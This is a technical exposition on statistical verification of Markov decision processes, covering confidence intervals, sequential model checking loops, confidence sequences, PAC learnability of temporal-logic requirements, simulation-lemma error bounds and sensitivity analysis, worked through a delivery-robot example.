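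When a policy has choices inside the skipped part, the method requires a separate estimate for every combination of choices. Ten states with two actions each already have 1,024 combinations. Meggendorfer and colleagues tried the method on parts of their models whose states can all reach one another, and found none where it saved samples. On simple chains of states, it reduced the number of samples by a factor of 1.23 on average and 2.01 at best.

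They evaluated these ideas on eight models from the PRISM benchmark suite, in several variants, and on a model of a Mars rover. The first experiment calculated how many samples are needed to learn every transition probability to a given precision, assuming the worst case for each method and $\delta=0.1$. Clopper–Pearson alone reduced the number by a factor of between 1.20 and 1.44. This is far less than the reduction for the robot, because the worst case is a probability near one half, where Hoeffding's inequality is tightest. Combining all the methods that do not depend on the specific requirement reduced the number by a factor of 1.75 on average.

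The second experiment measured bounds on the probability in an actual requirement. The researchers applied the standard method to a fixed set of samples and recorded the width of the resulting bounds. They then looked for the smallest subset of those samples from which the improved methods produced bounds at least as narrow.

| Model and requirement | Width of the bounds | Samples, standard recipe | Samples, improved methods |
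|---|---|---|---|
| Firewire, deadline | 0.075 | 56,160 | 24,732 |
| Pacman, crash | 0.172 | 1,560 | 99 |
| Zeroconf, deadline | 0.042 | 61,140 | 455 |
| Wireless network, deadline | 0.914 | 2,483,520 | 179,046 |

The improved methods cut the number of samples more than tenfold in six of the nine cases, but a large reduction does not always produce a useful guarantee. For the wireless network, the interval for the probability was still 0.91 wide after almost 2.5 million samples, and the improved methods merely reached the same width with fewer samples.

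The combined method also has a flaw. It used the Wilson interval with a correction that, according to a theorem in the paper, guarantees the stated confidence for every $p$. Budde and colleagues, who include all three researchers, later reported that the corrected interval can still fall short at high confidence levels when $p$ is close to 0 or 1. Those conditions are usual in safety work, where crashes are rare and each transition gets a tiny share of $\delta$. Switching to Clopper–Pearson should require few extra samples, since the two intervals needed almost the same number in the first experiment.

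### Data from runs that differ

All these sets assume that one fixed distribution produced the samples for each state-action pair. Mazumdar, Bujorianu and Wisniewski (2025) drop this assumption in *Data-Driven Robust Safety Verification for Markov Decision Processes*. Transition probabilities may differ slightly between runs, as when a robot works on both dry and wet days, but the distributions of any two runs must lie within a known Wasserstein distance $v$ of each other, where any two different states are one unit apart.

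Hoeffding's inequality still applies because it requires independent observations but not identical distributions. It puts the observed frequencies within a statistical radius $\rho$ of the average of the runs' distributions, with the stated confidence. Each run's distribution is within $v$ of that average. With the same confidence, a ball of radius $v+\rho$ around the observed frequencies therefore contains every distribution within $v$ of the average. Robust value iteration over this ball then gives the bound. For the robot, if the weather moves at most 0.01 of the probability between outcomes, the radius grows from 0.049 to 0.059 and the worst-case risk rises from 29.5% to 34.5%.

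Mazumdar and colleagues tested the method on a model with 20 states, two of them unsafe and eight of them goals. Every run ends within ten steps, and they set $v=0.2$. The true worst-case probability of reaching an unsafe state before a goal is 0.833. With 100,000 samples per distribution, the method gave a bound of about 0.93. Without $\rho$, it gave values between 0.831 and 0.835, some of which were below the true value and therefore not valid bounds.

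The proof has a gap because it divides the allowed error probability among the 20 possible next states, but not among the ten states and ten time steps at which the backward calculation uses an estimate. Dividing it by a further 100 raises the bound to 0.96. Most of the excess comes from adding 20 separate Hoeffding margins to get $\rho$. The $L_1$ bound also holds for runs that differ, because its proof uses only Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound. Using it here would reduce $\rho$ from 0.075 to 0.010 and the bound to 0.85, with the gap closed.

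The value of $v$ has to come from knowledge of the system. If each run supplies one step, engineers would expect a crash frequency of 1% both if every run had a crash probability of 0.01 ($v = 0$) and if one run in a hundred were certain to crash ($v = 1$). They cannot distinguish the two cases, however many such samples they collect.

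## Sampling until the bound is tight, and transitions never seen

Engineers who can run the system whenever they like can collect data until the bound is as tight as they want. Statistical model checking, which estimates a system's probabilities from sampled runs, usually does this for MDPs in a loop. A program samples some runs, counts the transitions, turns the counts into confidence intervals, and solves the resulting interval MDP for a lower and an upper bound on the probability of interest. It stops if the two bounds are less than a chosen $\varepsilon$ apart, and otherwise samples more runs. The goal is a PAC (probably approximately correct) guarantee that, with confidence at least $1-\delta$, the answer is within $\varepsilon$ of the true probability.

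Kueffner and colleagues found that most published versions of this loop rely on a faulty proof. These versions build each round's intervals with the full error probability $\delta$, as if it were the only round. But each round is another chance for the intervals to miss the true probabilities, and the loop may be more likely to stop in a round where they do. Kueffner and colleagues name six such works, two of which share an author with the critique.

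### Testing until the system passes

The earlier test for a crash probability below one in a million per step requires three million steps without a crash, and a system exactly at that limit has a 5% chance of passing. If the engineers extend the test whenever the system fails, they might also accept one crash in 4.7 million steps or two in 6.3 million. Each rule would be valid at 95% confidence if it were the only test planned, but the system has a 9.4% chance of passing at least one of the three. If the engineers keep extending the test in this way without limit, the system eventually passes with probability 1.

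That certainty follows from the law of the iterated logarithm. After $n$ tosses of a coin with probability $p$ of heads, the observed frequency typically differs from $p$ by about $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. Someone who watches forever, however, will again and again see differences close to

$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)\ln\ln n}{n}},$$

in both directions. The margin of an ordinary confidence interval shrinks like a constant divided by $\sqrt n$. Since $\ln\ln n$ grows without limit, although extremely slowly, the difference eventually exceeds the margin, whatever the constant. Every such interval will therefore exclude the true probability at some point.

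Kueffner and colleagues use this law to build a model on which the loop always gives a wrong answer. A run moves from its start to a middle state with probability $p$ and otherwise to a dead end. From the middle state it always reaches the goal, so the probability of success is $p$. The loop samples the first transition repeatedly, but samples the second so rarely that its interval stays at 0 to 1. The bounds on success are then 0 and $u$, where $u$ is the upper end of the interval for $p$. If the user chooses $\varepsilon=p$, the loop stops as soon as $u<p$, at which point the interval no longer contains $p$. This happens with probability 1, so the loop always ends with a false bound, even at a nominal confidence of 99.9%.

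The example is contrived, since $\varepsilon$ has to equal the unknown answer. It refutes the proofs, but it doesn't show that published results are wrong. Kueffner and colleagues found no case in which an existing program based on Hoeffding's inequality reliably fails. For a fair coin, the deviations given by the law of the iterated logarithm exceed Hoeffding's 95% margin only when $\ln n>40$, or after about $2\times10^{17}$ tosses. Clopper–Pearson intervals have less slack. According to an analysis by Frey (2010), which Kueffner and colleagues cite, these intervals lose their stated confidence for certain settings if sampling stops when the interval reaches a chosen width. Replacing Hoeffding's inequality with Clopper–Pearson is good advice for a fixed dataset, but inside an uncorrected loop it removes the slack that has been masking the error.

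### Splitting the error probability over rounds

The simplest repair gives each round its own share of $\delta$. If the shares add up to at most $\delta$, then by the union bound, the intervals of all rounds are valid simultaneously with confidence $1-\delta$, regardless of why the program stopped. Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019), in *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games*, used the shares $\delta/2$, $\delta/4$, $\delta/8$ and so on. Kueffner and colleagues know of no other earlier version of the loop that is sound, but they found a bug in this version's code for distributing the shares.

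Halving the share each time can stop the bounds from converging. If every round adds 100 samples of a transition, Hoeffding's margin in round $i$ is

$$\sqrt{\frac{i\ln 2+\ln(2/\delta)}{200\,i}} ,$$

which never falls below 0.059, so a program that needs a smaller margin runs forever. Doubling the number of samples in each round avoids this. So does using shares that shrink more slowly, such as $6\delta/(\pi^2 i^2)$, which also add up to $\delta$.

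### An interval that holds at every sample size

A confidence sequence removes the need for rounds. It provides an interval $C_n$ after every number of samples $n$, such that

$$\Pr(p\in C_n\text{ for every }n)\;\ge\;1-\delta .$$

An ordinary confidence interval guarantees this probability only for each $n$ separately. The loop needs the stronger property, because an interval is valid under every data-dependent stopping rule if and only if it has this property.

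One way to construct a confidence sequence uses an imaginary bet. Take a candidate value $q$ for the robot's crash probability. A gambler starts with one coin and, before each step, bets everything, putting a fraction $u$ on a crash and $1-u$ on no crash. The odds are fair if $q$ is correct, so a crash multiplies the gambler's money by $u/q$ and any other outcome multiplies it by $(1-u)/(1-q)$. If $q$ is the true crash probability, the average factor is

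$$q\cdot\frac{u}{q}+(1-q)\cdot\frac{1-u}{1-q}=1 ,$$

and no choice of $u$ makes money on average. By a result called Ville's inequality, the gambler then has at most a probability $\delta$ of ever reaching $1/\delta$ coins. Otherwise, stopping on reaching that sum would leave the gambler with more than one coin on average.

The confidence sequence consists of all values $q$ against which the gambler currently has less than $1/\delta$. The true value is missing from any of these sets with probability at most $\delta$, however long the test lasts. False values eventually drop out if the gambler learns from the data, for example by setting $u=(k+1)/(n+2)$ after $k$ crashes in $n$ steps. With this choice the product of all the factors simplifies, and $q$ stays in the interval as long as

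$$\binom nk q^k(1-q)^{n-k}\;>\;\frac{\delta}{n+1} .$$

The left side is the probability of exactly $k$ crashes in $n$ steps if $q$ is correct. For the robot's ten crashes in 1,000 steps, with $\delta=0.05$ divided among three transitions, the interval runs from 0.002 to 0.030, compared with 0.004 to 0.020 for Clopper–Pearson. Using confidence sequences for all three transitions lets the engineers check the result after every step and stop whenever they like, but it raises the worst-case risk per trip from 11% to about 17%. This is still below the 29.5% from Hoeffding's inequality.

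### The reported saving in samples

Kueffner and colleagues extended the bet to the whole distribution of next states, which avoids dividing $\delta$ among the individual transitions. They also merged the steps of the loop. Their program divides $\delta$ among the state-action pairs once, runs a confidence sequence for each pair, and improves the bounds as samples arrive. It uses the current bounds to direct sampling towards the actions that look best.

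The study compared 20 methods on benchmark models with between 62 and 345,120 states. It ran each method ten times per model, for at most two minutes per run, and counted the samples needed to reach a required precision. A method's score is its number of samples relative to the best method for each model, averaged over the models.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Confidence sequence for the whole distribution | 1.3 |
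| Confidence sequence for each transition, as constructed above | 1.5 |
| Rounds with Clopper–Pearson intervals, shares proportional to $1/i^2$ | 5.9 |
| Rounds with Hoeffding intervals, shares proportional to $1/i^2$ | 6.8 |
| Rounds with Hoeffding intervals, halved shares | 22 |
| Corrected version of the method of Ashok and colleagues | 50 |

The claim that the new program needs 50 times fewer samples on average comes from the last row. The best single method scores 1.3, so its own advantage is closer to a factor of 38. Part of that advantage comes from the length of the rounds, because the method of Ashok and colleagues samples a thousand times as many runs per round as the otherwise similar method that scores 22. Compared with the best version of the old loop, the reduction in samples is a factor of about 4.5. The scores also depend on counting runs that hit the time limit as twice the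 worst method's number of samples. Some required precisions were very loose. For one wireless network model, a program could stop with bounds almost 0.9 apart.

### When some transitions may be unknown

The calculations so far assume that the engineers know the support of each distribution, so that no possible next state is missing from the model. Researchers distinguish three levels of knowledge:

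- **White-box:** the engineers know every transition probability.
- **Grey-box:** they know the support of every distribution, but not the probabilities. Ashok and colleagues require only the number of possible next states, which is enough to tell when all of them have appeared.
- **Black-box:** they don't know the support either, but usually assume a number $p_{\min}>0$ such that every possible transition has probability at least $p_{\min}$.

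If neither the support nor $p_{\min}$ is known, no finite amount of data can give a useful general guarantee for an unlimited horizon. Suppose a machine that runs forever has completed a million steps without a crash. Its risk of eventually crashing is 0 if a crash is impossible, but 1 if the crash probability is one in a billion per step. Even in the second case, it would complete a million steps without a crash with probability 99.9%. An interval that covers both cases must run from 0 to 1. A longer test has the same problem if the crash probability is smaller.

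A deadline removes the difficulty. If a million steps pass without a crash, the crash probability is at most about three in a million per step at 95% confidence, so the risk over the next 1,000 steps is at most about 0.3%. The delivery robot's data put a positive lower bound on the probability of finishing, so its trips end and it doesn't need a deadline.

A known $p_{\min}$ helps because $n$ samples of a state-action pair miss a given possible transition with probability at most $(1-p_{\min})^n$. With $p_{\min}=0.01$ and 1,000 samples, that is $0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.00004. A pair can then have at most 100 possible next states, so the chance of missing any of them is at most about 0.4%. Ashok and colleagues use this to decide when a run is trapped. If a run keeps circling within a group of states, their program samples the actions that seem to stay there until the chance of having missed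 an exit is small enough. Kueffner and colleagues describe a test that adds up the lower bounds on the probabilities of a pair's observed transitions. Once the sum exceeds $1-p_{\min}$, the remaining probability is less than $p_{\min}$, so the pair can have no other transition.

However, $p_{\min}$ has to come from outside the data. Ashok and colleagues argue that it is often available, for example in chemistry, where bounds on reaction rates are typically known. For equipment failures, Kueffner and colleagues report the opposite argument, that engineers may know an error can occur without knowing how rare it is. Grey-box access suits that case better. In safety work, assuming $p_{\min}=0.01$ means treating every rarer failure as impossible. If $p_{\min}$ is instead one in a million, reducing the chance of missing a transition to 0.00004 takes about ten million samples of each state-action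 pair.

### Delayed Q-learning and learning a model

A 2014 algorithm was the first to give PAC guarantees for unbounded reachability in MDPs while needing only $p_{\min}$ and limits on the number of states and actions. *Learning algorithms for verification of Markov decision processes* (Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) gives a corrected and extended account of it. The algorithm adapts delayed Q-learning, which stores a few values for each state-action pair instead of counting every transition. It collects a large batch of samples for a pair, averages the current bounds of the states they led to, and only then updates the pair's own bounds.

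The batches are far too large for practical use. In an example from Ashok and colleagues, an action leads to the goal or to a dead end with probability 0.5 each. With $\delta=0.1$, the 2014 algorithm needs more than a billion steps before it can attempt its first update. Their method instead counts transitions and builds a model. If one of the first five samples reaches the goal and four reach the dead end, it can lower the upper bound on success from 1 to 0.68. After 500 samples, its bounds are about 0.1 apart.

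They ran their method for 30 minutes on 16 benchmark problems and calculated how many steps the 2014 algorithm would need before its first update.

| Model | States | Steps before first update, 2014 algorithm | Gap between bounds, grey-box | Gap between bounds, black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus protocol | 272 | $10^{338}$ | 0.009 | 0.17 |
| Pacman | 498 | $10^{1{,}801}$ | 0.0006 | 0.009 |
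| Zeroconf | 670 | $10^{5{,}998}$ | 0.00007 | 0.06 |
| Wireless network | 2,954 | $10^{9{,}947}$ | 0 | 0.87 |
| Firewire | 83,153 | $10^{129{,}430}$ | 0.006 | 1 |

Knowing the number of next states makes the bounds much tighter. The grey-box version, which uses this number, brought them within 0.01 of each other on 15 of the 16 problems, while the black-box version brought them within 0.1 on only six. Whenever the practical method stops, its bounds are valid with the stated confidence, but they may still be 0 and 1. Ashok and colleagues also prove that one sampling schedule can reach any desired precision, but it requires an infeasible number of runs.

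Brázdil and colleagues describe the main contribution of their algorithm as a proof that such guarantees are possible at all. That proof also needed correction, because the 2014 version applied an inequality for independent events to dependent events. Brázdil and colleagues found a similar mistake in the original 2006 paper on delayed Q-learning.

### Which requirements a program can learn to satisfy

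Not knowing about rare transitions also limits how well a program can choose a policy. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) prove this in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* with a pair of models, which can be pictured as a room with two buttons. Each press of the correct button opens the way to the goal with probability $p$, each press of the other opens a trapdoor with probability $p$, and otherwise nothing happens. The left button is correct in one model and the right button in the other. Someone who knows which is correct can keep pressing it and reach the goal with probability 1.

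Until a press has an effect, the data contain no information about which button is correct. With probability $(1-p)^N$, none of $N$ presses has any effect, and any method of choosing then fails at least half the time in one of the two models. Keeping the probability of a bad policy below $\delta$ therefore requires

$$\tfrac12(1-p)^N\le\delta,\qquad\text{or}\qquad N\ge\frac{\ln(2\delta)}{\ln(1-p)} .$$

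For $\delta=0.05$, that is about 2,300 presses if $p=0.001$ and 2.3 million if $p$ is one in a million. No fixed $N$ works for every $p$, even if the program can restart after each fall.

Yang and colleagues extend the argument to all LTL formulas. They call a formula PAC-learnable if some algorithm finds a near-optimal policy in every MDP, using a number of samples polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$, $1/\delta$ and the numbers of states and actions. A formula is PAC-learnable exactly when it is finitary, meaning that a fixed number of initial steps always determines whether a run satisfies it. "No crash in the next 100 steps" is finitary, but "never crash" and "eventually reach the charger" are not. In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Alur and colleagues independently proved a similar result, that no PAC algorithm exists for safety requirements in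 general, and therefore none exists for long-run average reward, which can encode such requirements.

These theorems concern algorithms that know nothing about the size of the transition probabilities. Knowing $p_{\min}$ limits how large $N$ has to be in the button example, which is why the algorithms of Brázdil and Ashok are possible. Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2024) published a PAC algorithm for LTL and all other ω-regular requirements. Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026) write in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* that this line of work relies on the mixing time, roughly the number of steps a system takes to settle into its long-run behavior. Kueffner and colleagues object that the mixing time is as hard to compute as the answer itself. They also list the 2024 algorithm among those that reuse the full $\delta$ in every round.

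Palasamudram and colleagues drop the requirement that learning finish after a known number of samples. Their algorithm learns a policy that maximizes the probability of reaching a goal. In stage $k$, it uses $1/2^k$ as its guess for $p_{\min}$ and as the value of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, and runs a PAC algorithm based on the one by Ashok and colleagues. Eventually the guess for $p_{\min}$ is small enough to be correct, and $\varepsilon$ is smaller than the gap between the best and next-best deterministic memoryless policies, so any near-optimal policy of this kind is exactly optimal. The error probabilities of the stages have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail, and every policy the algorithm produces from some stage on is optimal.

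Le and colleagues had proved in 2024 that learning can converge for LTL requirements, by translating them into average rewards. The new proof shows how the point of convergence depends on the smallest transition probability and the gap between policies. But a user who doesn't know these two numbers can't tell when the algorithm has reached that point. For example, if the rarest transition has probability one in a million, the guess for $p_{\min}$ is too high until stage 20, and the user can't tell this from the output of stage 19.

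## How errors in transition probabilities become errors in the risk

Robust value iteration computes a worst-case risk from margins on the transition probabilities, but it doesn't show how quickly the error grows with run length or which transition probabilities matter most, which engineers may also want to know. Suppose the delivery robot's true crash probability is 0.02 per step instead of the estimated 0.01, and its continuation probability is 0.79 instead of 0.80. The true risk per trip is then 0.02/0.21, or 9.5%, almost twice the estimate of 5%.

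### A fixed number of steps

The total variation distance between two distributions is half their $L_1$ distance, and for the robot it is 0.01. We assume that at every state-action pair, the estimated distribution is within total variation $\varepsilon$ of the true one. A confidence set can guarantee this at its confidence level.

Two such distributions overlap in at least $1-\varepsilon$ of their probability. For the robot, the smaller of the two crash probabilities is 0.01, the smaller continuation probability is 0.79 and the finish probability is 0.19 in both models, which adds up to 0.99. A program could therefore simulate the estimated and the true system side by side so that, from the same state and action, both draw the same next state with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. While the two histories agree, the policy chooses its actions in the same way in both. The two runs are still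 identical after $H$ steps with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^H$, and identical runs either both enter $U$ or both avoid it. Writing $r_H$ for the unsafe probability over $H$ steps, $P$ for the true transition function and $\hat P$ for the estimate, we get

$$\big|r_H(\pi,P)-r_H(\pi,\hat P)\big|\;\le\;1-(1-\varepsilon)^H\;\le\;H\varepsilon .$$

*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) obtains the same power of $1-\varepsilon$ by tracking how much the two systems' state distributions overlap after each step. The bound cannot be improved without further information. If a machine never crashes in one model and crashes with probability $\varepsilon$ per step in the other, its risk over $H$ steps is 0 in the first and exactly $1-(1-\varepsilon)^H$ in the second.

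Over five steps, the robot's true risk is 6.6% and its estimated risk is 3.4%. The difference is 3.2 percentage points, and the bound is 4.9. Over 100 steps, the difference is 4.5 points and the bound is 63. The bound includes a chance that the true and estimated systems diverge at each of the 100 steps, although the robot's trips last only about five steps on average.

The bound also requires many more samples when the horizon is long. Guaranteeing an error of at most one percentage point over 1,000 steps with $H\varepsilon$ requires $\varepsilon=0.00001$. With the $L_1$ inequality used earlier, that takes about 24 billion samples of a single state-action pair with three possible next states.

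If a designer picks the policy with the lowest estimated risk, its true risk can exceed the lowest achievable risk by up to twice the bound on the estimation error. This is because the estimate may be too low for the chosen policy and too high for the best one, each by as much as the bound. Lobel and Parr give this argument for rewards, and it applies unchanged to risks.

### The simulation lemma

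Reinforcement learning researchers know results of this kind as the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002 to study how much an agent has to explore. The lemma usually concerns total reward. If each step earns between 0 and 1, the rewards are known exactly and the discount factor is $\gamma$, the expected discounted rewards $V$ and $\hat V$ of a policy in the two models satisfy

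$$|V-\hat V|\;\le\;\frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ appears twice because an error can occur at any step and can then affect all the rewards that follow. Without discounting, the corresponding bound over $H$ steps is $\varepsilon H(H-1)/2$. The error in an unsafe probability grows only in proportion to $H$. A run can enter $U$ for the first time only once, so the total that an error can affect is at most 1.

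Lobel and Parr found that the usual proof of the lemma overstates how errors compound. It adds a fresh error of $\varepsilon$ at every step, as though the two systems could keep parting after they had already parted. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\varepsilon=0.02$, the lemma allows an error of 198, although no policy can earn more than 100 in total. Their own bound,

$$|V-\hat V|\;\le\;\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon)},$$

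gives 66, and they construct a pair of models that reaches it. For very small $\varepsilon$ the two bounds agree.

### Weighting the errors by visits

These bounds use one worst-case $\varepsilon$ for all states. An exact formula shows what each error contributes. Fix a memoryless policy, so that both models are Markov chains, and let $r(s)$ and $\hat r(s)$ be the true and estimated risks from state $s$ with no deadline. In every state where the run is still going, $r(s)=\sum_{s'}P(s,s')\,r(s')$, and likewise for the estimate. Subtracting one equation from the other and rearranging gives

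$$r(s)-\hat r(s)=\sum_{s'}P(s,s')\big(r(s')-\hat r(s')\big)+g(s),\qquad g(s)=\sum_{s'}\big(P(s,s')-\hat P(s,s')\big)\,\hat r(s').$$

The term $g(s)$ is the one-step error, the mistake that comes from using the wrong distribution once and the estimated risks afterwards. The rest is the error at the next state, to which the same equation applies. Repeating the substitution along the run collects one $g$ for every state visited, so

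$$r(s_0)-\hat r(s_0)=\sum_s N(s)\,g(s),$$

where $N(s)$ is the expected number of visits to $s$ in the true system. This requires every true run to end, with probability 1, in an unsafe state or in a state where both models put the risk at 0. With a deadline the formula needs no such condition, but $\hat r$ then depends on the number of steps left.

For the robot, the one-step error is $0.01\times 1-0.01\times 0.05=0.0095$. The true system runs for $1/0.21=4.76$ steps on average. The product is 0.045, exactly the difference between 5% and 9.5%.

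The formula also shows that errors of the same size can change the risk by very different amounts. If the missing 0.01 of continuation probability had gone to finishing instead of crashing, the total variation distance would still be 0.01, but the one-step error would be only $-0.0005$ and the true risk would be 4.8%. An error that moves probability between two equally risky next states has no effect on the risk.

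Engineers can't compute $N(s)$ or $g(s)$ without the true probabilities. However, the two models can swap roles, which gives an equally exact formula with the visits $\hat N(s)$ of the estimated system and the risks of the true one. Since true risks lie between 0 and 1, it follows that

$$\big|r(s_0)-\hat r(s_0)\big|\;\le\;\sum_s \hat N(s)\,\varepsilon(s),$$

where $\varepsilon(s)$ is the total variation error at $s$. This bound needs only the estimated model and a margin for each state. The estimated robot is under way for five steps on average, so an error of 0.01 can change its risk by at most 5 points. With the margin of 0.049 that Hoeffding's inequality gave for 1,000 steps, the change is at most 24.5 points, which together with the estimated 5% makes the 29.5% found earlier.

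Reinforcement learning papers use both versions for discounted rewards. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) adds up the one-step errors along runs of the true system. It argues that, since Lobel and Parr have shown such bounds to be tight, further progress must come from how researchers train the model. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) instead averages the total variation error over visits in the estimated model and multiplies it by $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$. The factor of 2 is unnecessary because only the spread between the highest and lowest values matters. Under either version, a model may be badly wrong in places the policy never goes, so a model accurate enough for one policy can be useless for a new policy that does go there.

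### When a tiny error changes the risk from 0 to 1

Without a deadline, a machine that keeps running has a risk of 0 if it cannot crash and 1 if it crashes with any positive probability $\varepsilon$ per step, as in the earlier example of a million steps without a crash. The visit formula explains this jump. A machine that can crash runs for $1/\varepsilon$ steps on average, and each step contributes an error of $\varepsilon$, so the errors add up to 1 however small $\varepsilon$ is.

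The jump therefore requires both a missing transition and runs of unlimited length. If the engineers had overlooked a way for the robot to crash with probability 0.001 per step, the risk would rise by at most half a percentage point, because trips are estimated to average five steps.

Solan (2000), in *Continuity of the Value in Stochastic Games*, used the same two-state example and proved that such jumps occur only when the support changes, meaning that a transition appears or disappears. Otherwise, long-run values converge as the probabilities converge to their true values. The theorem covers two-player games, of which MDPs are a special case. The proof relies on the overly optimistic estimate that changing every transition probability by at most 1% changes the payoff by at most 1%. For example, a system that has to pass two states, each with probability 0.5, succeeds about 2% more often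 if both probabilities rise by 1%. The theorem still holds because continuity requires only that the change in payoff shrink to zero as the changes in the probabilities do.

### Bounds that depend on the number of states

If the two models have the same support, it is possible to bound the error without any reference to the length of a run. Chatterjee (2011), in *Robustness of Structurally Equivalent Concurrent Parity Games*, measures the distance between them by a ratio. Let $\rho$ be the smallest number such that no transition probability in either model exceeds its counterpart by more than a factor of $1+\rho$. For every ω-regular requirement, the probabilities of satisfying it in the two models then differ by at most

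$$(1+\rho)^{2|S|}-1 ,$$

where $|S|$ is the number of states. If engineers know only that every probability is right to within $d$, and the smallest positive one is $\eta$, they can use $d/\eta$ in place of $\rho$.

The exponent comes from a formula by Freidlin and Wentzell, in which the probability of ending in a given state is a ratio of two polynomials in the transition probabilities. Every term is non-negative and has at most $|S|$ transition probabilities as factors. The numerator and the denominator can therefore each change by a factor of at most $(1+\rho)^{|S|}$. The robot's risk, $0.01/(0.01+0.19)$, is the simplest case of this formula.

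Solan had published a similar bound in 2003. *Marginal Values of a Stochastic Game* (Attia, Oliu-Barton and Saona, 2024) restates it as $4|S|\rho/(1-2|S|\rho)$ for rewards of at most 1, and infinite once $2|S|\rho$ reaches 1. For small $\rho$ it is about twice Chatterjee's bound. Attia and colleagues note that the ratio need not include transitions from a state back to itself.

The true crash probability for the robot is twice the estimate, so $\rho=1$. With three states, Chatterjee's bound on the difference between two probabilities is $2^6-1=63$, and Solan's is infinite. Both are useless here, because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. Chatterjee's bound would guarantee an error of at most 5 points only if every transition probability were right to within 0.8% of its own value. Estimating a crash probability of 0.01 that accurately would take almost six million recorded steps.

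The proof first bounds the ratio of the two risks, which is a stronger result than the final statement, and the exponent only needs to count states where the run is still going. The robot has one such state, so its true risk is at most $2^2\times 5\%=20\%$. A bound on the ratio is especially useful for rare events. If a model with ten states has the right support and every probability has a relative error of at most 1%, an estimated risk of one in a million means a true risk of at most 1.22 in a million. The bound $H\varepsilon$ could only establish that with an extremely small $\varepsilon$.

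Chatterjee uses a random walk to show that, for small errors, no bound of this type can grow more slowly with the number of states. Suppose the walk starts in the middle of a line of 21 states, with one end unsafe and the other safe. If both directions are equally likely, the risk is 50%. If the probability of moving towards the unsafe end is 0.501 in every state, the risk is 51%. Chatterjee's bound allows a change of 8.8 percentage points, so even for this walk it is almost nine times too large.

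### Solving the interval model instead

The alternative to a general formula is to run robust value iteration with the margins as input. The table compares the actual change in the robot's risk with the change each method allows, in percentage points, when every probability is within 0.01 of its estimate.

| | Five steps | No deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Actual change | 3.2 | 4.5 |
| Interval model | 3.4 | 5.0 |
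| Expected visits times 0.01 | 3.4 | 5.0 |
| $1-(1-\varepsilon)^H$ | 4.9 | 100 |
| Chatterjee's bound | Not applicable | 6,300 |

The visit bound does as well as the interval model here because the worst error moves probability from finishing, where the risk is 0, to crashing, where it is 1. The visit bound does much worse in the random walk, which lasts 100 steps on average. With an error of 0.001 per step, it allows the risk to change by 10 points. The interval model gives the exact answer of 1 point because it accounts for the difference in risk between a state's two neighbours, which is only 10 points, so each step adds an error of 0.0001 to the risk.

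An engineer with a finite model and margins for its probabilities therefore has little reason to use a general bound for the final guarantee. General bounds are useful before such a model exists, for example to plan how much data to collect or to prove that a learning algorithm works. They also hold for every policy and every choice of unsafe states at once, whereas the interval model needs a new calculation for each combination.

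### Which transition probability matters most

The visit formula also leads to sensitivity analysis, which measures how strongly the risk responds to a small change in each probability. For a very small change, the two models have almost the same visits and risks, so it no longer matters which model supplies them. If the transition probabilities depend on a parameter $\theta$, then

$$\frac{\partial r(s_0)}{\partial\theta}=\sum_s N(s)\sum_{s'}\frac{\partial P(s,s')}{\partial\theta}\,r(s').$$

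At the robot's estimated probabilities, moving a small amount of probability from finishing to crashing raises the risk by 5 times that amount. Moving it from continuing to crashing raises the risk by 4.75 times the amount, and moving it from finishing to continuing by only 0.25 times. For the error of 0.01 in the example, the derivative predicts a rise of 4.75 percentage points. The actual rise is slightly smaller, 4.5 points, because a higher crash probability also shortens the trips.

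A derivative describes only small changes, so you can't use it to detect a nearby jump. The machine that crashes with probability $\varepsilon$ per step has a risk of 1 for every positive $\varepsilon$, so the derivative of its risk is 0 at all of those values, even though the risk drops to 0 at $\varepsilon = 0$.

Badings, Junges and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Sensitivity Analysis for Parametric Robust Markov Chains*, use derivatives to decide where to collect data. In their example, a vehicle follows a fixed route to deliver a package in an area with five types of terrain. On each type it slips, and fails to move, with an unknown probability. The estimates give an expected travel time of 25.5 steps, although the true value is 21.6. (The method works for any expected total, including an unsafe probability.)

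| Terrain | Samples so far | Estimated slip probability | Effect of slip probability on travel time | Effect of one more sample on the upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0.50 | 16.00 | −2.74 |
| 2 | 36 | 0.42 | 2.93 | −0.02 |
| 3 | 30 | 0.63 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 60 | 0.53 | 22.96 | −0.07 |
| 5 | 22 | 0.41 | 8.59 | −0.16 |

Travel time is most sensitive to the slip probability on terrain 4, but one more sample from terrain 1 would lower the upper bound on travel time about 40 times as much as one more from terrain 4. Terrain 1 has only 12 samples, so the upper limit on its slip probability from Hoeffding's inequality at 90% confidence is 0.85, at which each move would take almost seven attempts on average. The limit for terrain 4 is 0.69. Data collection should therefore be guided by the derivative of the worst-case bound with respect to the number of samples, not the derivative of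 the estimated travel time with respect to the slip probability.

Computing the derivative of the worst-case risk requires differentiating through the choice of worst-case transition probabilities. The risk varies smoothly as long as small changes leave these probabilities at the same corner of each interval set. The derivative may not exist where the sorting algorithm switches to a different corner, for example when the probability left to assign runs out exactly as one transition reaches its upper bound. Badings and colleagues detect such cases, and they assume that no transition's probability can fall to zero.

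For models with thousands of parameters, they find the largest derivatives with a single linear program instead of solving one system of equations per parameter. Because $N(s)$ in the formula above doesn't depend on $\theta$, the expected visits could also be calculated once and reused for every parameter. On an ordinary Markov chain with 1.28 million states and 1,000 parameters, computing the expected reward took 903 seconds and finding the largest derivative took 1,550 seconds. For interval models, computing the worst case takes most of the time. With 20,000 states and 100 parameters, it took 1,276 seconds, and finding the largest derivative then took 2.4 seconds. With 80,000 states, the worst-case calculation exceeded the one-hour limit.

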